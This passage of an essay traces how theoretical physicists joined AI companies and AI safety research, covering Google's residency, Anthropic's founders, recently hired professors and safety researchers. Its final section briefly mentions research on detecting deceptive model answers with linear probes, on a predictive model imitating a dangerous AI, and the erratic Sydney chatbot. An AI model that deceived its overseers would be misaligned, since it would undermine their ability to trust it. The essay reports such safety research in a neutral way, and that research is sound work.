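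The residency suited theorists because they could apply before they had published anything on machine learning. Google (2017) named physics among the fields that applicants for the 2018 class might come from. Theorists could apply for postdocs as well, but anyone with a postdoc offer probably had to answer it about three months before hearing from Google. Applications for the residency closed on 8 January 2018, one day after the usual deadline for high-energy theorists to answer postdoc offers, and successful applicants heard by early April.

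Samuel Schoenholz joined in the first class. He had worked on glasses and other disordered materials, whose atoms don't form a regular pattern. *Combining Machine Learning and Physics to Understand Glassy Systems* (Schoenholz, 2017) summarises several papers that used machine learning to build a theory of such materials, so he may have used it as a tool before he arrived. At Google he first studied the networks themselves, trying to calculate in advance which deep networks researchers could train.

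Yasaman Bahri followed in 2017, after a PhD in condensed-matter theory at Berkeley under Ashvin Vishwanath. She studied how large numbers of strongly interacting quantum particles behave. In August 2016, while still a graduate student, she gave a machine learning seminar at Google's New York office. One of her earliest machine learning papers compares very wide neural networks to Gaussian processes, a standard statistical method for predicting unknown values from known ones. She finished the residency in 2018 and became a research scientist at Google in 2019.

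After a PhD in theoretical physics at Cambridge, Sam Smith joined a London start-up and helped to develop a medical chatbot. A year later he moved to the United States for Google's residency, where he studied stochastic gradient descent, a training method that adjusts a model's weights after each small random batch of examples instead of after the full set. Smith wrote that he had complete control over his research and couldn't recommend the programme more highly. Google published his comments on the page where it invited applications, so it probably chose them because they were favourable.

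Atish Agarwala, a resident in the 2019 class, is harder to classify. He had a physics PhD from Stanford but describes his field as theoretical biology, mainly mathematical models of evolution. He used a theorist's methods on a subject closer to biophysics.

Metz and Liu report that when the first class finished, many residents stayed at Google Brain as full-time employees and others started PhDs in machine learning. A second PhD would have been a long step back for someone who already had one in physics. The main attraction for theorists was presumably the chance of a research job at the end of the year, but they risked returning to the physics job market a year older, perhaps with no new physics papers, if Google didn't hire them.

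### Research jobs without a training year

Adam Brown left university physics for Google in 2018. He had earned his PhD at Columbia, held appointments at Princeton and Stanford, and taught general relativity. His research covered the big bang, black holes and the long-term fate of the universe, according to the Aspen Center for Physics' *Meet Our Physicists*. He now leads Blueshift, a Google DeepMind team that tries to improve the scientific and reasoning abilities of AI models. The biography doesn't include his reasons for leaving or what he first worked on at Google.

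Dan Roberts moved back and forth between physics and AI for years. He told Sequoia Capital that he took an AI course as an undergraduate and dismissed the subject because it consisted largely of hand-written rules. A year or two later, as a student in Britain, he discovered machine learning, which made more sense to him because programs learned from examples. In 2012 he co-founded Diffeo, a start-up whose software suggested new material to people as they wrote documents.

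Roberts still went on to an academic career in physics. He did a PhD in high-energy theory at MIT on quantum gravity, the attempt to combine gravity with quantum mechanics, then a postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to his website, danintheory, he next became a research scientist at Facebook AI Research in New York, then chief technology officer of Diffeo. Salesforce bought Diffeo in 2019, so he must have joined Facebook before then. Much of his AI research applied methods from theoretical physics to neural networks, and he wrote a textbook on the subject with Sho Yaida.

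Roberts was running an AI company before he finished his physics training, and he joined Facebook several years later, so his move into AI has no single date.

He explained the wider movement by saying that physicists who left academia used to go into quantitative finance, and later into data science. Machine learning then offered industry work that felt more like physics, because researchers could quickly test a theory with an experiment. He also thought coincidence, herd behaviour and physicists' suitability for the work played a part.

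Getting hired could be difficult even for someone with a strong research record. In an undated careers talk at Berkeley Lab, a physicist who had joined Google described two ways to get a job there. Applicants for research scientist jobs had to present their research. New PhDs could instead apply as software engineers, but had to pass a general programming interview. "Most physicists fail this step," the speaker wrote on one slide. The speaker had spent three months preparing, and had become curious about Google because a physics classmate worked there.

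A theorist with no machine learning papers would probably have struggled in the research interview too. The residency was valuable partly because it gave people time to write such papers.

### Dario Amodei

Dario Amodei helped to bring at least one theorist into AI, though he isn't one by training. He began his graduate studies at Princeton in theoretical physics, but after his father died of a rare illness in 2006, he switched to biology to work on human disease, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025). TMTPost (钛媒体) dates his first serious thoughts of biophysics to a spring 2007 conversation with Michael Berry, a neuroscience professor whose laboratory he joined.

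In his conversation with Midha, Amodei gave another reason for choosing neuroscience. He said he became interested in AI near the end of his undergraduate degree but didn't know how to work on it, and the brain was the closest thing to an intelligence that he could study. He could have had both motives, but this account leaves out his start in theoretical physics and makes his route to AI look more direct than it was.

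As a postdoc at Stanford, Amodei studied proteins in and around tumours. He came to think that understanding biology would take hundreds or thousands of researchers, and that AI might eventually do their work. Around that time, the AI researcher Andrew Ng was hiring for a new group at the Chinese search company Baidu, with a budget of $100 million. Ng contacted Amodei, who applied.

Ng's team was unsure about Amodei's application because his background looked like biology to them. Greg Diamos, an early member, then read the code Amodei had written at Stanford and encouraged the others to hire him. Amodei started in November 2014. Because his programming was what impressed Diamos, Big Technology's account gives little support to the idea that AI companies were already looking for physicists.

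Amodei later moved to Google Brain, stayed ten months, and joined OpenAI in 2016. His sister Daniela had worked at Stripe under Greg Brockman, who co-founded OpenAI. In a conversation Anthropic published among its co-founders, she recalls introducing the two men and telling Brockman that Dario was the smartest person she knew.

### Part-time work from a university

A professor could work at an AI company without resigning. Surya Ganguli, who had a PhD in string theory but had turned to neuroscience and machine learning, had been on the Stanford faculty since 2012. According to his CV, he worked at Google Brain one day a week from February 2017 to March 2020. He got tenure at Stanford during that time, and began a research position at Facebook in June 2020. He stayed a professor, so he doesn't count as a mover, but he gave physicists at Google a close link to a university laboratory.

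Kaplan left physics gradually, through part-time work. His mother wrote science fiction, and his childhood question of whether anyone could build a faster-than-light spaceship led him to physics. He took his first degree at Stanford and his PhD at Harvard, with a thesis called *Aspects of Holography*, according to Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD*. Holography here is the idea that a theory with gravity can be equivalent to one without gravity in fewer dimensions.

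At Harvard, Kaplan also worked with the theorist Nima Arkani-Hamed on scattering amplitudes. Wolchover writes that they helped open lines of research that physicists are still pursuing. Kaplan then did a postdoc at SLAC, a national laboratory run by Stanford, and joined Johns Hopkins in 2012.

Kaplan was frustrated with slow progress in physics, and had also become "a little bit bored", he told start-up founders in a talk, *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI* (Kaplan, 2025). When friends told him that AI was becoming important, he didn't believe them at first, because people had been working on it for 50 years. He remembered the support vector machine from his student days, a method that sorts examples into two groups by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, and it had not seemed exciting.

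Amodei helped change Kaplan's mind. In the co-founders' conversation, Amodei recalls showing Kaplan what the models could do and pointing out how general they were until Kaplan agreed, without ever explicitly pitching AI to him. Kaplan's own summary is that he was bored with physics and wanted to spend more time with his friends.

Sources differ on when Kaplan moved, mostly because he did it in stages. His part-time start in early 2018 fits his recollection that he had been a professor for about six years by then. He was a research consultant at OpenAI from January 2019 to December 2020, according to Lessie, a website that compiles career profiles. Wolchover puts his departure from physics in 2019. In his 2025 talk, Kaplan said he had been working on AI for about six years, which also points to 2019.

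He never entirely left academia. The Hertz Foundation describes him as both Anthropic's chief science officer and an associate professor at Johns Hopkins, where he has taught deep learning. He could therefore spend about a year learning the subject, and two more working with OpenAI, without resigning his professorship. A postdoc on a three-year contract would have struggled to do the same, because a year spent on machine learning would have used up a third of the time they had to impress a physics department.

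In 2016 Kaplan doubted that established physicists would change careers, but less than two years later he was starting to do so himself. Part-time work may explain the difference, since his doubt was about people leaving physics, and he didn't have to leave at first.

Kaplan has given different reasons for the move. *Looking Back at AI Scaling with Anthropic Co-Founder Jared Kaplan* (Nature and Science Podcast, 2023) describes an interview in which he talked about fundamental questions concerning the universe, intelligence and the mind. He told Wolchover that AI might be the most important thing to happen in our lifetimes. When talking with his co-founders, he mentioned boredom and friends. These reasons could all be true, but boredom was a reason to leave physics, while his friends better explain why he chose AI.

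In his new field, Kaplan first asked how much the amount of data and the size of a network matter, which he called "the dumbest possible question". Other researchers had told him that learning "converges exponentially", and he asked whether they were sure it didn't follow some other curve.

### Sam McCandlish

Sam McCandlish was younger than Kaplan and had no professorship to return to. In a profile from the year he finished at Brandeis University, before starting a PhD at Stanford, he named his main interests as elementary particles, string theory, gravity and the rapid expansion of the early universe (McCandlish, 2012). His doctoral research was on quantum gravity, and he co-authored several papers on holography, the subject of Kaplan's thesis.

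The Org's *Sam McCandlish* also lists a postdoc at Boston University, as part of the Simons Bootstrap Collaboration. Physicists who use the bootstrap method try to work out a quantum theory's properties from general requirements, such as its probabilities adding up to one. McCandlish later joined OpenAI, in 2018, and built a team there to study how training changes as models grow. Wikipedia's *Draft:Sam McCandlish* credits him as an author of a 2018 OpenAI post.

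In the co-founders' conversation, Kaplan says he thinks he helped recruit McCandlish. If the dates are right, Kaplan had been studying machine learning for less than a year at the time and didn't yet have his consulting job at OpenAI. Recruiting McCandlish would fit what he had told Karnofsky in 2016, that physicists find jobs in other fields through other physicists.

### Friends and co-authors

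The friendships among Anthropic's founders began before their work on AI. Chris Olah, another co-founder, recalls in the conversation published by Anthropic that he met Amodei and Kaplan on a visit to the San Francisco area when he was 19. Both were postdocs then, Kaplan at SLAC and Amodei at Stanford, so they worked near each other years before either joined an AI company.

Kaplan and Amodei had also both held fellowships from the Hertz Foundation, which supports PhD students in science and engineering. According to Hertz Foundation's *Dan Roberts, PhD*, so had Roberts and his Diffeo co-founders, John Frank and Max Kleiman-Weiner. The fellowship seems to have mattered for Diffeo, but Kaplan and Amodei could have met in other ways, and both could have won it simply because they were outstanding students.

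At Google, the connections came through Ganguli's group at Stanford. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein had been a visiting scholar there before joining the company, according to a biography from ICLR, a machine learning conference. He co-authored the first two papers Schoenholz wrote as a resident, and Ganguli co-authored one of them. They had submitted that paper by January 2017, a month before Ganguli began spending one day a week at Google. In 2018, Bahri published a paper with Schoenholz, Sohl-Dickstein, Jeffrey Pennington, Jaehoon Lee and Roman Novak.

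The circle also wrote for physicists. In 2020 Bahri, Schoenholz, Pennington, Sohl-Dickstein, Ganguli and Jonathan Kadmon published a review of the statistical mechanics of deep learning in a condensed-matter physics journal, where theorists could read it without opening a machine learning journal. Physicists could also meet some of them at physics conferences. In early 2019 Bahri spoke about machine learning at the Aspen Center for Physics and at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara.

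The Google and Anthropic circles also overlapped. Bahri lists a paper she wrote with Kaplan, Lee, Ethan Dyer and Utkarsh Sharma on why scaling laws arise. But people can become co-authors after they change fields, so a joint paper doesn't prove that one of them recruited another.

Friendship is better documented than shared supervisors as a route into the field. Kaplan and Amodei both remember the conversations that drew Kaplan in, while none of these theorists has credited a common PhD adviser with the move. The closest case is Ganguli's laboratory, but Sohl-Dickstein was a visitor there and did his PhD in neuroscience at Berkeley.

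A friend could tell a theorist that a job existed, explain what the work was like, and recommend them to an employer who had never heard of their thesis subject. This was especially useful before 2018, when few theorists had made the move and a physics department would have had little advice. But friends weren't essential, since anyone could apply to the residency, and Misha Laskin got his start by emailing OpenAI researchers he had never met.

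Recruiting through friends also limits who hears about the jobs. Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Amodei had all studied or worked at Stanford or SLAC, within an hour's drive of Google and OpenAI. The others had PhDs from universities such as Berkeley, MIT and Cambridge. Those universities train many of the strongest theorists, so the physicists may have been recruited for their ability as well as their connections. Comparing them with equally well-published theorists from universities far from California would help separate the two explanations.

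## Who has moved since 2021, and on what terms?

Until 2020, theorists joined AI companies mostly through friends, part-time work or traineeships open to people from many subjects. Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in early 2021, deliberately hired physicists because it wanted talented people who could learn machine learning on the job. Since late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have also hired established professors, some of whom still hold their university posts.

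### Anthropic's physicist pipeline

钛媒体 reports that Daniela Amodei has called part of Anthropic's hiring a "Physicist Pipeline". The company looked for very bright people who were good at quantitative analysis and used to thinking about the big picture, then trained them in machine learning research. The name sounds more formal than the hiring she described to the Future of Life Institute in March 2022.

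At that point Anthropic most needed engineers, because experiments on large models require a lot of custom software. It also wanted people who had done well in other technical subjects, and Daniela Amodei suggested that those from fields fairly close to machine learning apply for its residency. Physicists, neuroscientists and computational biologists had already joined.

Newcomers learned largely from colleagues, who ran small training courses for one another. An expert on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, would explain them at several levels, including an introduction for operations and policy staff. Staff often programmed in pairs. Researchers wrote code and engineers contributed to research, so a theorist probably had to start programming early. The staff was small enough to eat lunch together every day, and much of the teaching could be informal.

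Daniela Amodei said Anthropic hired outsiders because the field was still new enough for them to learn, which gave the company more people to choose from, and because she thought a wider range of backgrounds led to better research. Dario Amodei added that recruits from other fields didn't directly apply what they already knew but thought about problems differently.

He explained the preference more fully in his 2023 conversation with Midha. He said so much is already known in biology that someone six months into the field is very unlikely to do groundbreaking work. He said AI was younger and changing quickly, so a talented generalist could often outperform people with years of experience, and knowing a lot about older methods could even be a disadvantage. According to Amodei and Midha, the founders had believed from the start that a team with enough physicists and a few infrastructure engineers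 could improve faster than larger, richer teams.

Amodei's argument about talented generalists applies to mathematicians and chemists as well as physicists. He said the founders thought of physicists as a pool of talent because several founders were physicists themselves. The argument also weakens as the field ages, since a newcomer now has far more to learn than one did in 2021.

The founders wanted physicists' abilities more than their theories. Dario Amodei called the group "empirically minded" and contrasted its approach with a more philosophical or theoretical one. A string theorist who joined was therefore expected to run experiments, perhaps for the first time.

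Other companies have since shown the same preference. 钛媒体 reports that in 2026 the unnamed founder of a Chinese internet company specifically asked to interview people trained in physics for AI jobs.

### Hiring professors for their physics

Amodei's argument gives a company little reason to recruit a well-known professor, whose main advantage is knowing a lot about physics. But by 2025 AI models were good enough to help with physics research, which made that knowledge useful. 量子位's *中科大少年班天才离职OpenAI，哈佛史上最年轻华人正教授，只待了5个月* (2026) describes an exchange in which scientists could supply hard questions and judge the answers, while the companies supplied models, computing power and engineers.

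Alex Lupsasca, who studies black holes, was the first person to join OpenAI for Science, a team under Kevin Weil, according to Axios' *OpenAI hires black hole physicist in broader science push* (2025). His role is to help shape the company's research in theoretical physics and guide how its models work on long scientific problems. He had been an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University since 2022 and had won a 2024 New Horizons in Physics Prize. Simons Foundation's *Alex Lupsasca, Ph.D* gives his title at OpenAI as "resident scientist".

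Lupsasca had been sceptical of AI. When he tried ChatGPT in early 2025, he found it useful for routine administration but not for working out what the laws of physics predict, according to OpenAI Academy's *How Alex Lupsasca learned to trust AI for real physics* (2026). Later the model reproduced some hidden symmetries, which are changes that leave a set of equations the same, though not obviously. The Decoder's *OpenAI builds 'AI for Science' team to advance computational discovery* reports that he joined the team after GPT-5 Pro solved, in minutes, complex problems that usually take researchers days.

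OpenAI Academy belongs to his employer, which had an obvious interest in promoting the story of a converted sceptic. Reproducing a known result is also an easier test than finding a new one, because the model may have seen the answer in training. OpenAI had other reasons to hire him besides the research. Axios reports that the company hoped the science team would give it more credibility among researchers and help it compete with Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hiring a prize-winning professor could help with that whatever his research produced.

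News came out in late May 2026 that Xi Yin, a more senior recruit, was joining OpenAI. He works on string theory, quantum field theory and quantum gravity. He finished his PhD at Harvard in 2006 and became a full professor there in 2015, at 31. In April 2026, he told The Harvard Crimson that AI, under heavy human supervision, had made the programming in his research at least 100 times faster. He said it wrote code in weeks that would have taken him ten years, and that he could now attempt projects he would once have ruled out as too much work.

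Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic in July 2026. He had joined the University of Maryland in August 2016, according to his physics department biography. 张, relaying a report by The Information, mistakenly places him at the University of Virginia. Before Maryland, he spent three years at Station Q, a Microsoft research group in Santa Barbara. At Maryland he studied both quantum materials and deep learning, so unlike many of Anthropic's early physicists, he already worked on machine learning when he joined the company.

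At least one recruit came from cosmology. Siddharth Mishra-Sharma, whose physics research has included work on dark matter, is both an assistant professor of physics and of computing and data sciences at Boston University and a member of technical staff at Anthropic. According to his homepage, he works on the scientific abilities of Anthropic's Claude models.

AI companies still recruit younger people such as Yao Shunyu as well as professors. But a theorist can now get a job at one because of their physics, whereas in 2021 they would mostly have been hired to learn something else.

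### Three kinds of job

Many theorists at AI companies build models. Yao worked on reinforcement learning for Claude, and Misha Laskin worked on reward models for Google's Gemini. A reward model scores another model's answers, and training then adjusts that other model to earn higher scores. Such work requires mathematics and programming but hardly any knowledge of particles or black holes, and it usually results in a product rather than a paper.

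Others study how models learn, as Barkeshli did at Maryland. Dan Roberts, now at OpenAI, gave a practical reason for such research in his interview with Sequoia Capital. He pointed to the gap between AI systems and biological brains, and argued that new ideas would matter more as cost limited how much larger models could get. A company that understood learning better might be able to improve a model without making it much bigger.

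Using models to do physics is the newest job, and the one closest to a theorist's old work. Lupsasca brings problems from his own field and checks the model's work on them. Theorists seem to be a minority in this work at Anthropic, which reports that many of the people improving its models' scientific abilities come from biophysics, chemistry and neuroscience.

People outside the companies can do some of this too. Matt von Hippel, the physicist who writes the 4gravitons blog, challenged AI companies to solve a problem from his former subfield, and Anthropic published his account as *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*. In particle theory, the number of loops is the number of levels of quantum correction in a calculation, and each extra loop usually makes the calculation much harder.

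One person can do more than one of these jobs. Lupsasca uses OpenAI's models for physics and also advises on how they should reason, which is part of building them. A physics problem that the current model can't solve can become a test for the next one.

The kind of job matters to anyone who may want to return to university physics. A theorist who uses models for physics can stay in the same field and keep publishing papers that a hiring committee can read. One who studies how models learn may publish less physics but can still show a department scientific work. Someone who builds a company's main models may have nothing to show for several years of work because the company keeps the results secret.

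### Leave, resignation and two jobs at once

A professor on leave can return to the same job, usually after a year or two. A sabbatical is leave that professors typically earn after several years of teaching, often with some pay. A professor who resigns has to be hired again to return. In high-energy theory, that could mean competing with postdocs for very few openings, although a department might create a post for someone as well known as Yin.

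Lupsasca and Mishra-Sharma have chosen to hold both a university job and one at an AI company. Vanderbilt University's *Prof. Alex Lupsasca begins research with OpenAI for Science* (2025) says that Lupsasca works with OpenAI in addition to his research at the university. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes him as having "paused" a promising academic career. That may fairly describe how he spends his time, but he has kept his professorship. If a mover is someone whose job is mainly in AI, he and Mishra-Sharma count only if they spend most of their time on their company jobs.

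Holding two jobs can be risky for an assistant professor. Many US universities decide on tenure in about the sixth year, which for Lupsasca would be around 2028. The reviewers will probably look at his papers and teaching, and may not know how to judge work that belongs to OpenAI. A professor who already has tenure would mainly lose time if a year at a company went badly.

The terms of Barkeshli's move are unclear. 张 notes that another recruit, Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California, went to Google DeepMind on sabbatical, but doesn't say whether Barkeshli did too. A listing on a department's website doesn't show whether someone has resigned, because universities keep listing people on leave and can be slow to remove those who have resigned.

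Leave can also turn into resignation. Joey Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, expects most colleagues on sabbatical at AI labs to stay in industry. He told The Information that after using a company's computers, he would find it very hard to go back to doing research with graduate students who had little equipment. Ideally, professors would return to teach what they had learned in industry, but he doubts this will continue. His reasoning applies more to people who train large models than to theorists who can work with a blackboard and an ordinary chatbot subscription.

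Time in industry doesn't necessarily harm an academic career. 量子位 reports that Su Weijie (苏炜杰), a professor at the Wharton business school, joined OpenAI in May 2026 during a sabbatical and was promoted to full professor at the same time. He isn't a physicist, and the university presumably based the promotion on his earlier work.

A year at an AI company is much riskier for a postdoc than for a professor on leave, because nobody keeps a permanent job open for the postdoc. When Yao left Berkeley for Anthropic, he gave up a temporary post that would have ended anyway, but returning to academia would have meant applying for postdocs again.

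### Leaving the labs

In early November 2026, a little over five months after the news of his move, Yin announced that he was leaving OpenAI. He wrote that the experience had been wonderful but he wanted to leave early and explore new directions. He thanked Lupsasca and another colleague, Boris Alexeev, for helping him adapt to his first job at a company, and Roberts for his support.

Yin didn't say where he was going. The Harvard physics department's page *Xi Yin* lists him as a professor, so he may only have taken leave and may return. Some people online guessed, without offering evidence, that he would join Discovery Loop, an AI company whose founders include Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist.

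He doesn't seem to have lost faith in AI. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, warned that AI companies were treating famous problems as a contest and producing answers faster than people could understand them. Yin publicly supported a reply by the mathematician Timothy Nguyen, who argued that tools have always changed what it means to understand mathematics. In April, Yin had said he would be happy for AI to find an answer as long as someone could verify it, and that finding it himself was secondary. He might have disliked the job, finished what he came to do or received a better offer.

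Most of the others who are known to have left went to different AI companies. Yao went from Anthropic to Google DeepMind, and Laskin left DeepMind to co-found Reflection AI, which aims to offer an open alternative to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Jiang Xu, the physics PhD who had joined OpenAI, went back to China to start a company that develops models for robots. He expects AI to spread from text, where data are most plentiful, to other areas. None of these three returned to physics research.

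The known cases probably understate how many theorists go back to physics, because people who found companies attract attention, while someone who tries a lab for a year and returns to a physics department may not appear in any news report.

### Do AI companies waste physicists?

Andrew Strominger, a Harvard theorist, had taught Lupsasca in graduate school. When Lupsasca took the job at OpenAI, Strominger told him that physics needed him more than Silicon Valley did, the Harvard Gazette reports. Strominger was also unimpressed with ChatGPT, which had given him clever-sounding answers that turned out to be wrong.

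His objection was about what physics would lose. A harsher complaint is that the companies put theorists to work on small improvements that a good engineer could make. Dario Amodei's account lends this some support, because if recruits from other fields seldom apply their old knowledge directly, much of a theorist's long training goes unused. Very few people can do Lupsasca's research on black holes, while a large company can find someone else to tune a model.

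Lupsasca's move to OpenAI helped physics in at least one case. Despite his doubts, Strominger tried a more advanced OpenAI model on a problem that had stumped him and his collaborators, about scattering amplitudes for gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The model solved it after 12 hours, according to the Harvard Society of Fellows' *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). Strominger, Lupsasca, Alfredo Guevara and others wrote a paper on the result, which they call the first significant AI-driven discovery in theoretical physics.

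We can't tell from one success what Lupsasca would have discovered if he had worked only at Vanderbilt. We also can't learn much from it about theorists who build models, whose contribution to physics is indirect. They may still contribute a lot, because a slightly better model can help thousands of researchers at once. If Yin is right that AI made his programming 100 times faster, even a small share in that improvement could be worth more to physics than several good papers. But the same model might have arrived only a few weeks later without any particular theorist, in which case that person's move would have added little.

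The complaint is also stronger for professors than for postdocs. Lupsasca's position was secure enough for him to continue his research, so he could have spent his time at OpenAI on that instead. A postdoc who couldn't find a permanent job might have gone to a hedge fund, in which case physics would have lost them anyway.

Strominger got his result without leaving Harvard. Theorists who want to use AI for physics may not need to join a company if it gives them access to its best models. It probably helped Strominger, though, that one of his former students worked at the company whose models he used.

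## How did physicists come to work on AI safety?

Theorists who joined companies to build models usually describe AI as a better research problem than physics. Those who went into AI safety tend to say they were also worried about AI's dangers. Several had read the arguments about dangerous AI years earlier and left the problem to other people, but changed their minds as language models improved. They needed money and teaching to get started, which often came from a small grant or a fellowship lasting a few months.

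### What the work asks of a newcomer

Some safety jobs are mostly software engineering, such as writing tests for dangerous abilities and running them on successive versions of a model. Physicists can learn to do this, but it uses little of what they know. Interpretability and the theory of learning are closer to their training, because both involve looking for a few quantities that explain a system with billions of parts.

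People who recruit physicists also argue that safety research is short of theory. *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge*, an announcement for a research hackathon, describes interpretability as a field led by experiments and calls physics the most promising source of the missing theory. The organisers had reason to flatter physicists, because they wanted them to sign up. Jesse Hoogland, who runs the safety research organisation Timaeus, told Hsu that his group's work uses the same mathematics and notation as statistical physics, which gave him an advantage over other newcomers.

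That work is based on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. It describes a learner that considers every possible setting of a network's weights and favours those that fit the data. Each group of similar settings has a free energy of roughly

F = nL + λ log n,

where n is the number of examples, L is the average loss and λ measures how complex the solution is. The learner prefers the solution with the lowest F, much as a physical system settles into the state with the lowest free energy. Suppose one solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 10, and a more accurate but more complex one has L = 0.09 and λ = 40. The learner will prefer the simple solution until it has seen about 31,000 examples, then switch. A physicist would call this a phase transition, like water freezing.

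Safety researchers would like to detect such switches because a model might acquire a new ability or way of making decisions at one of them. But companies train networks with a version of the step-by-step method that Michael Douglas described to string theorists, not by weighing every possible setting, and it is still unclear how well the theory applies to that method.

Safety researchers also disagree about whether theory can help in time. Hoogland described one camp that starts from an idealised superintelligence and works backwards, and another that starts from current models and improves them step by step. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the best-known group in the first camp, concluded that its kind of theory probably wouldn't be ready soon enough. Hoogland places himself between the two. Like Yao Shunyu, he compares AI to the steam engine, but he expects engineers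 to need theory once trial and error becomes too expensive.

### Steven Byrnes

Steven Byrnes took up AI safety as a hobby. By his own account, his Berkeley PhD and Harvard postdoc both mixed theory and experiment, so he isn't strictly a theorist. He then spent six years at Draper, a non-profit laboratory in the Boston area, on projects ranging from atomic clocks to satellites.

In 2016 he read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of machines that outthink people. He told Shapira in the interview *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* that he saw this as a problem for AI researchers and hoped they would deal with it. His hobby at the time was checking whether cold fusion, a supposed nuclear reaction at room temperature, was real. After four years and 29 blog posts he concluded that it wasn't. In 2018 or 2019 he chose his next subject, the safety of artificial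 general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He expected to do little more than comment on other people's posts.

Byrnes's first contributions were a few blog posts about GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Then he heard a podcast in which the entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins argued that most of the human brain runs a single learning algorithm. Byrnes wondered what this would mean for safety if future AI worked the same way. Nobody else in the field seemed to be asking, so he taught himself neuroscience when he wasn't working or looking after his children.

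Byrnes unexpectedly received funding for a year of full-time research. He announced in 2021 that Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, had given him the grant through a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and a randomly chosen winner decides how to give it away. He said in the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* that the Astera Institute, a foundation in California, hired him around 2022.

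Byrnes now studies what programmers should reward if they build an AI that learns the way the brain does. People feel compassion partly because of innate drives, so he tries to work out how those drives operate and whether a programmer could write something similar. He told Shapira in 2025 that he didn't yet have a workable plan.

### Adam Jermyn and Stefan Heimersheim

Adam Jermyn was a theoretical astrophysicist who finished a Cambridge doctorate in 2018, spent a year at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics, and then worked at the Flatiron Institute in New York until 2022. The Simons Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, Ph.D* describes his research at Flatiron on turbulence inside stars and on software for calculating how stars age. He then became an independent safety researcher. Jermyn writes on his website that he expects AI to transform the world soon and wants to make sure the change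 goes well.

By August 2022 Jermyn was posting about safety on LessWrong, a discussion site where many safety researchers publish. In October he and two collaborators posted a study of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things and make a network hard to interpret. They treated a network's dimensions as a limited supply that its features have to share. If two features share one dimension equally, each has a capacity of one half, and the network can't fully separate them.

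The following January, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considered how to use a powerful text predictor safely. One danger it discussed was that the model might predict what another, dangerous AI would write. Within a year of leaving astrophysics, Jermyn had worked on both a mathematical question about networks and a strategic one about how to use them. He later joined Anthropic to work on interpretability.

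Stefan Heimersheim also has a Cambridge doctorate in astronomy. He worked on the 21-centimetre radio waves that hydrogen gas emits, which cosmologists use to study the early universe. The Org's *Stefan Heimersheim* lists a role in a Cambridge student group on existential risks and a short time as a scholar at MATS, a mentored fellowship in safety research. He then worked at two safety organisations, Apollo Research and FAR.AI. He left FAR.AI in February 2026 and is now at Google DeepMind, according to FAR.AI's profile, *Stefan Heimersheim*.

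ML Anthology's page *Heimersheim, Stefan* includes a 2025 paper on detecting deception with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers inside a model, with the weights chosen to separate two kinds of behaviour, here honest and deceptive answers. These pages list Heimersheim's jobs but don't explain why he took them. He joined a student group on existential risk while in astronomy, which suggests that he was already concerned about such risks.

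### Jesse Hoogland

Hoogland has a master's degree in theoretical physics from Amsterdam but no PhD, so he doesn't count as a mover either. He read *Superintelligence* in 2015 and thought that somebody should work on the problem, but that it was a long way off. After finishing his degree in 2021, he spent a year at a health start-up. By then AI systems were starting to write software, and he felt what he called a "rising sea of dread". He told Hsu that if AI was about to determine the whole future, his other career choices hardly mattered.

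Jesse Hoogland entered the field through MATS in the winter of 2022–23, mentored by Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the paper with Jermyn. He became interested in how models change during training, according to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*. He helped organise two conferences on the subject, which produced a research plan. In June 2023 he and others began planning Timaeus, according to *Announcing Timaeus*. By early 2026 Timaeus had 10 to 20 staff.

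His first notable contribution was therefore a research plan and an organisation. He could start the organisation so soon partly because the field was tiny. He estimates that it had a few hundred researchers when he joined and between 1,000 and 2,000 in February 2026.

### Paul Riechers

Paul Riechers gave up a likely permanent job in physics. He took his doctorate at UC Davis under Jim Crutchfield, who developed computational mechanics, a theory of how well anyone can predict a process and how much they need to remember to do so. He then spent five years as a research fellow in Singapore, according to MATS. In a 2024 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (episode 36), he recalled that Crutchfield's group used to dismiss neural networks as unprincipled. ChatGPT's release unsettled him, but he didn't think he had anything to offer.

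Then Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a safety researcher Riechers didn't know, wrote to tell him that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety. Riechers thought he sounded crazy and explained that the theory wouldn't apply, because it describes processes that unfold in time, while a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction. During their conversations, Riechers realised that what the model can infer does change over time, as it reads more text. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who had been training rats, helped him with the details of transformers.

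Their central idea is easiest to see with a process that has three hidden states. An observer who sees only its output can hold a belief b, a list of three probabilities that add up to 1, and all the possible beliefs fill a triangle. After seeing a symbol x, the observer should change the belief to

b′ = bT(x) / (the sum of the entries of bT(x)).

Each entry in the table T(x) is the probability that the process, starting in one state, produces x and moves to another. Riechers and Shai predicted that the internal numbers of a transformer trained on the process's output would contain the same pattern of points. Shai told AXRP that they could see the pattern form during training. He also said that applying the theory to the largest models would take an enormous amount of work.

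Riechers was about to take a job in Spain that would have led to tenure. Instead he asked people he knew at Google and elsewhere how he could contribute, and they suggested MATS. Some worried it might be too junior for him, but he attended in early 2024 and valued being surrounded by people who understood machine learning. He and Shai then founded Simplex, which has a grant from Astera (Mahalingam, 2025, *Understanding intelligence*). Riechers called the research exciting and "a moral imperative".

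### Michael Winer

Michael Winer left one of the most prestigious places in theoretical physics. In *AI chased me from academia*, an essay from the summer of 2026, he traces his decision to a Twitter thread about Sydney, an erratic chatbot that Microsoft built into its search engine. Reading the thread convinced him that AI would overtake people and cut short his physics career. He became so anxious that he saw a therapist.

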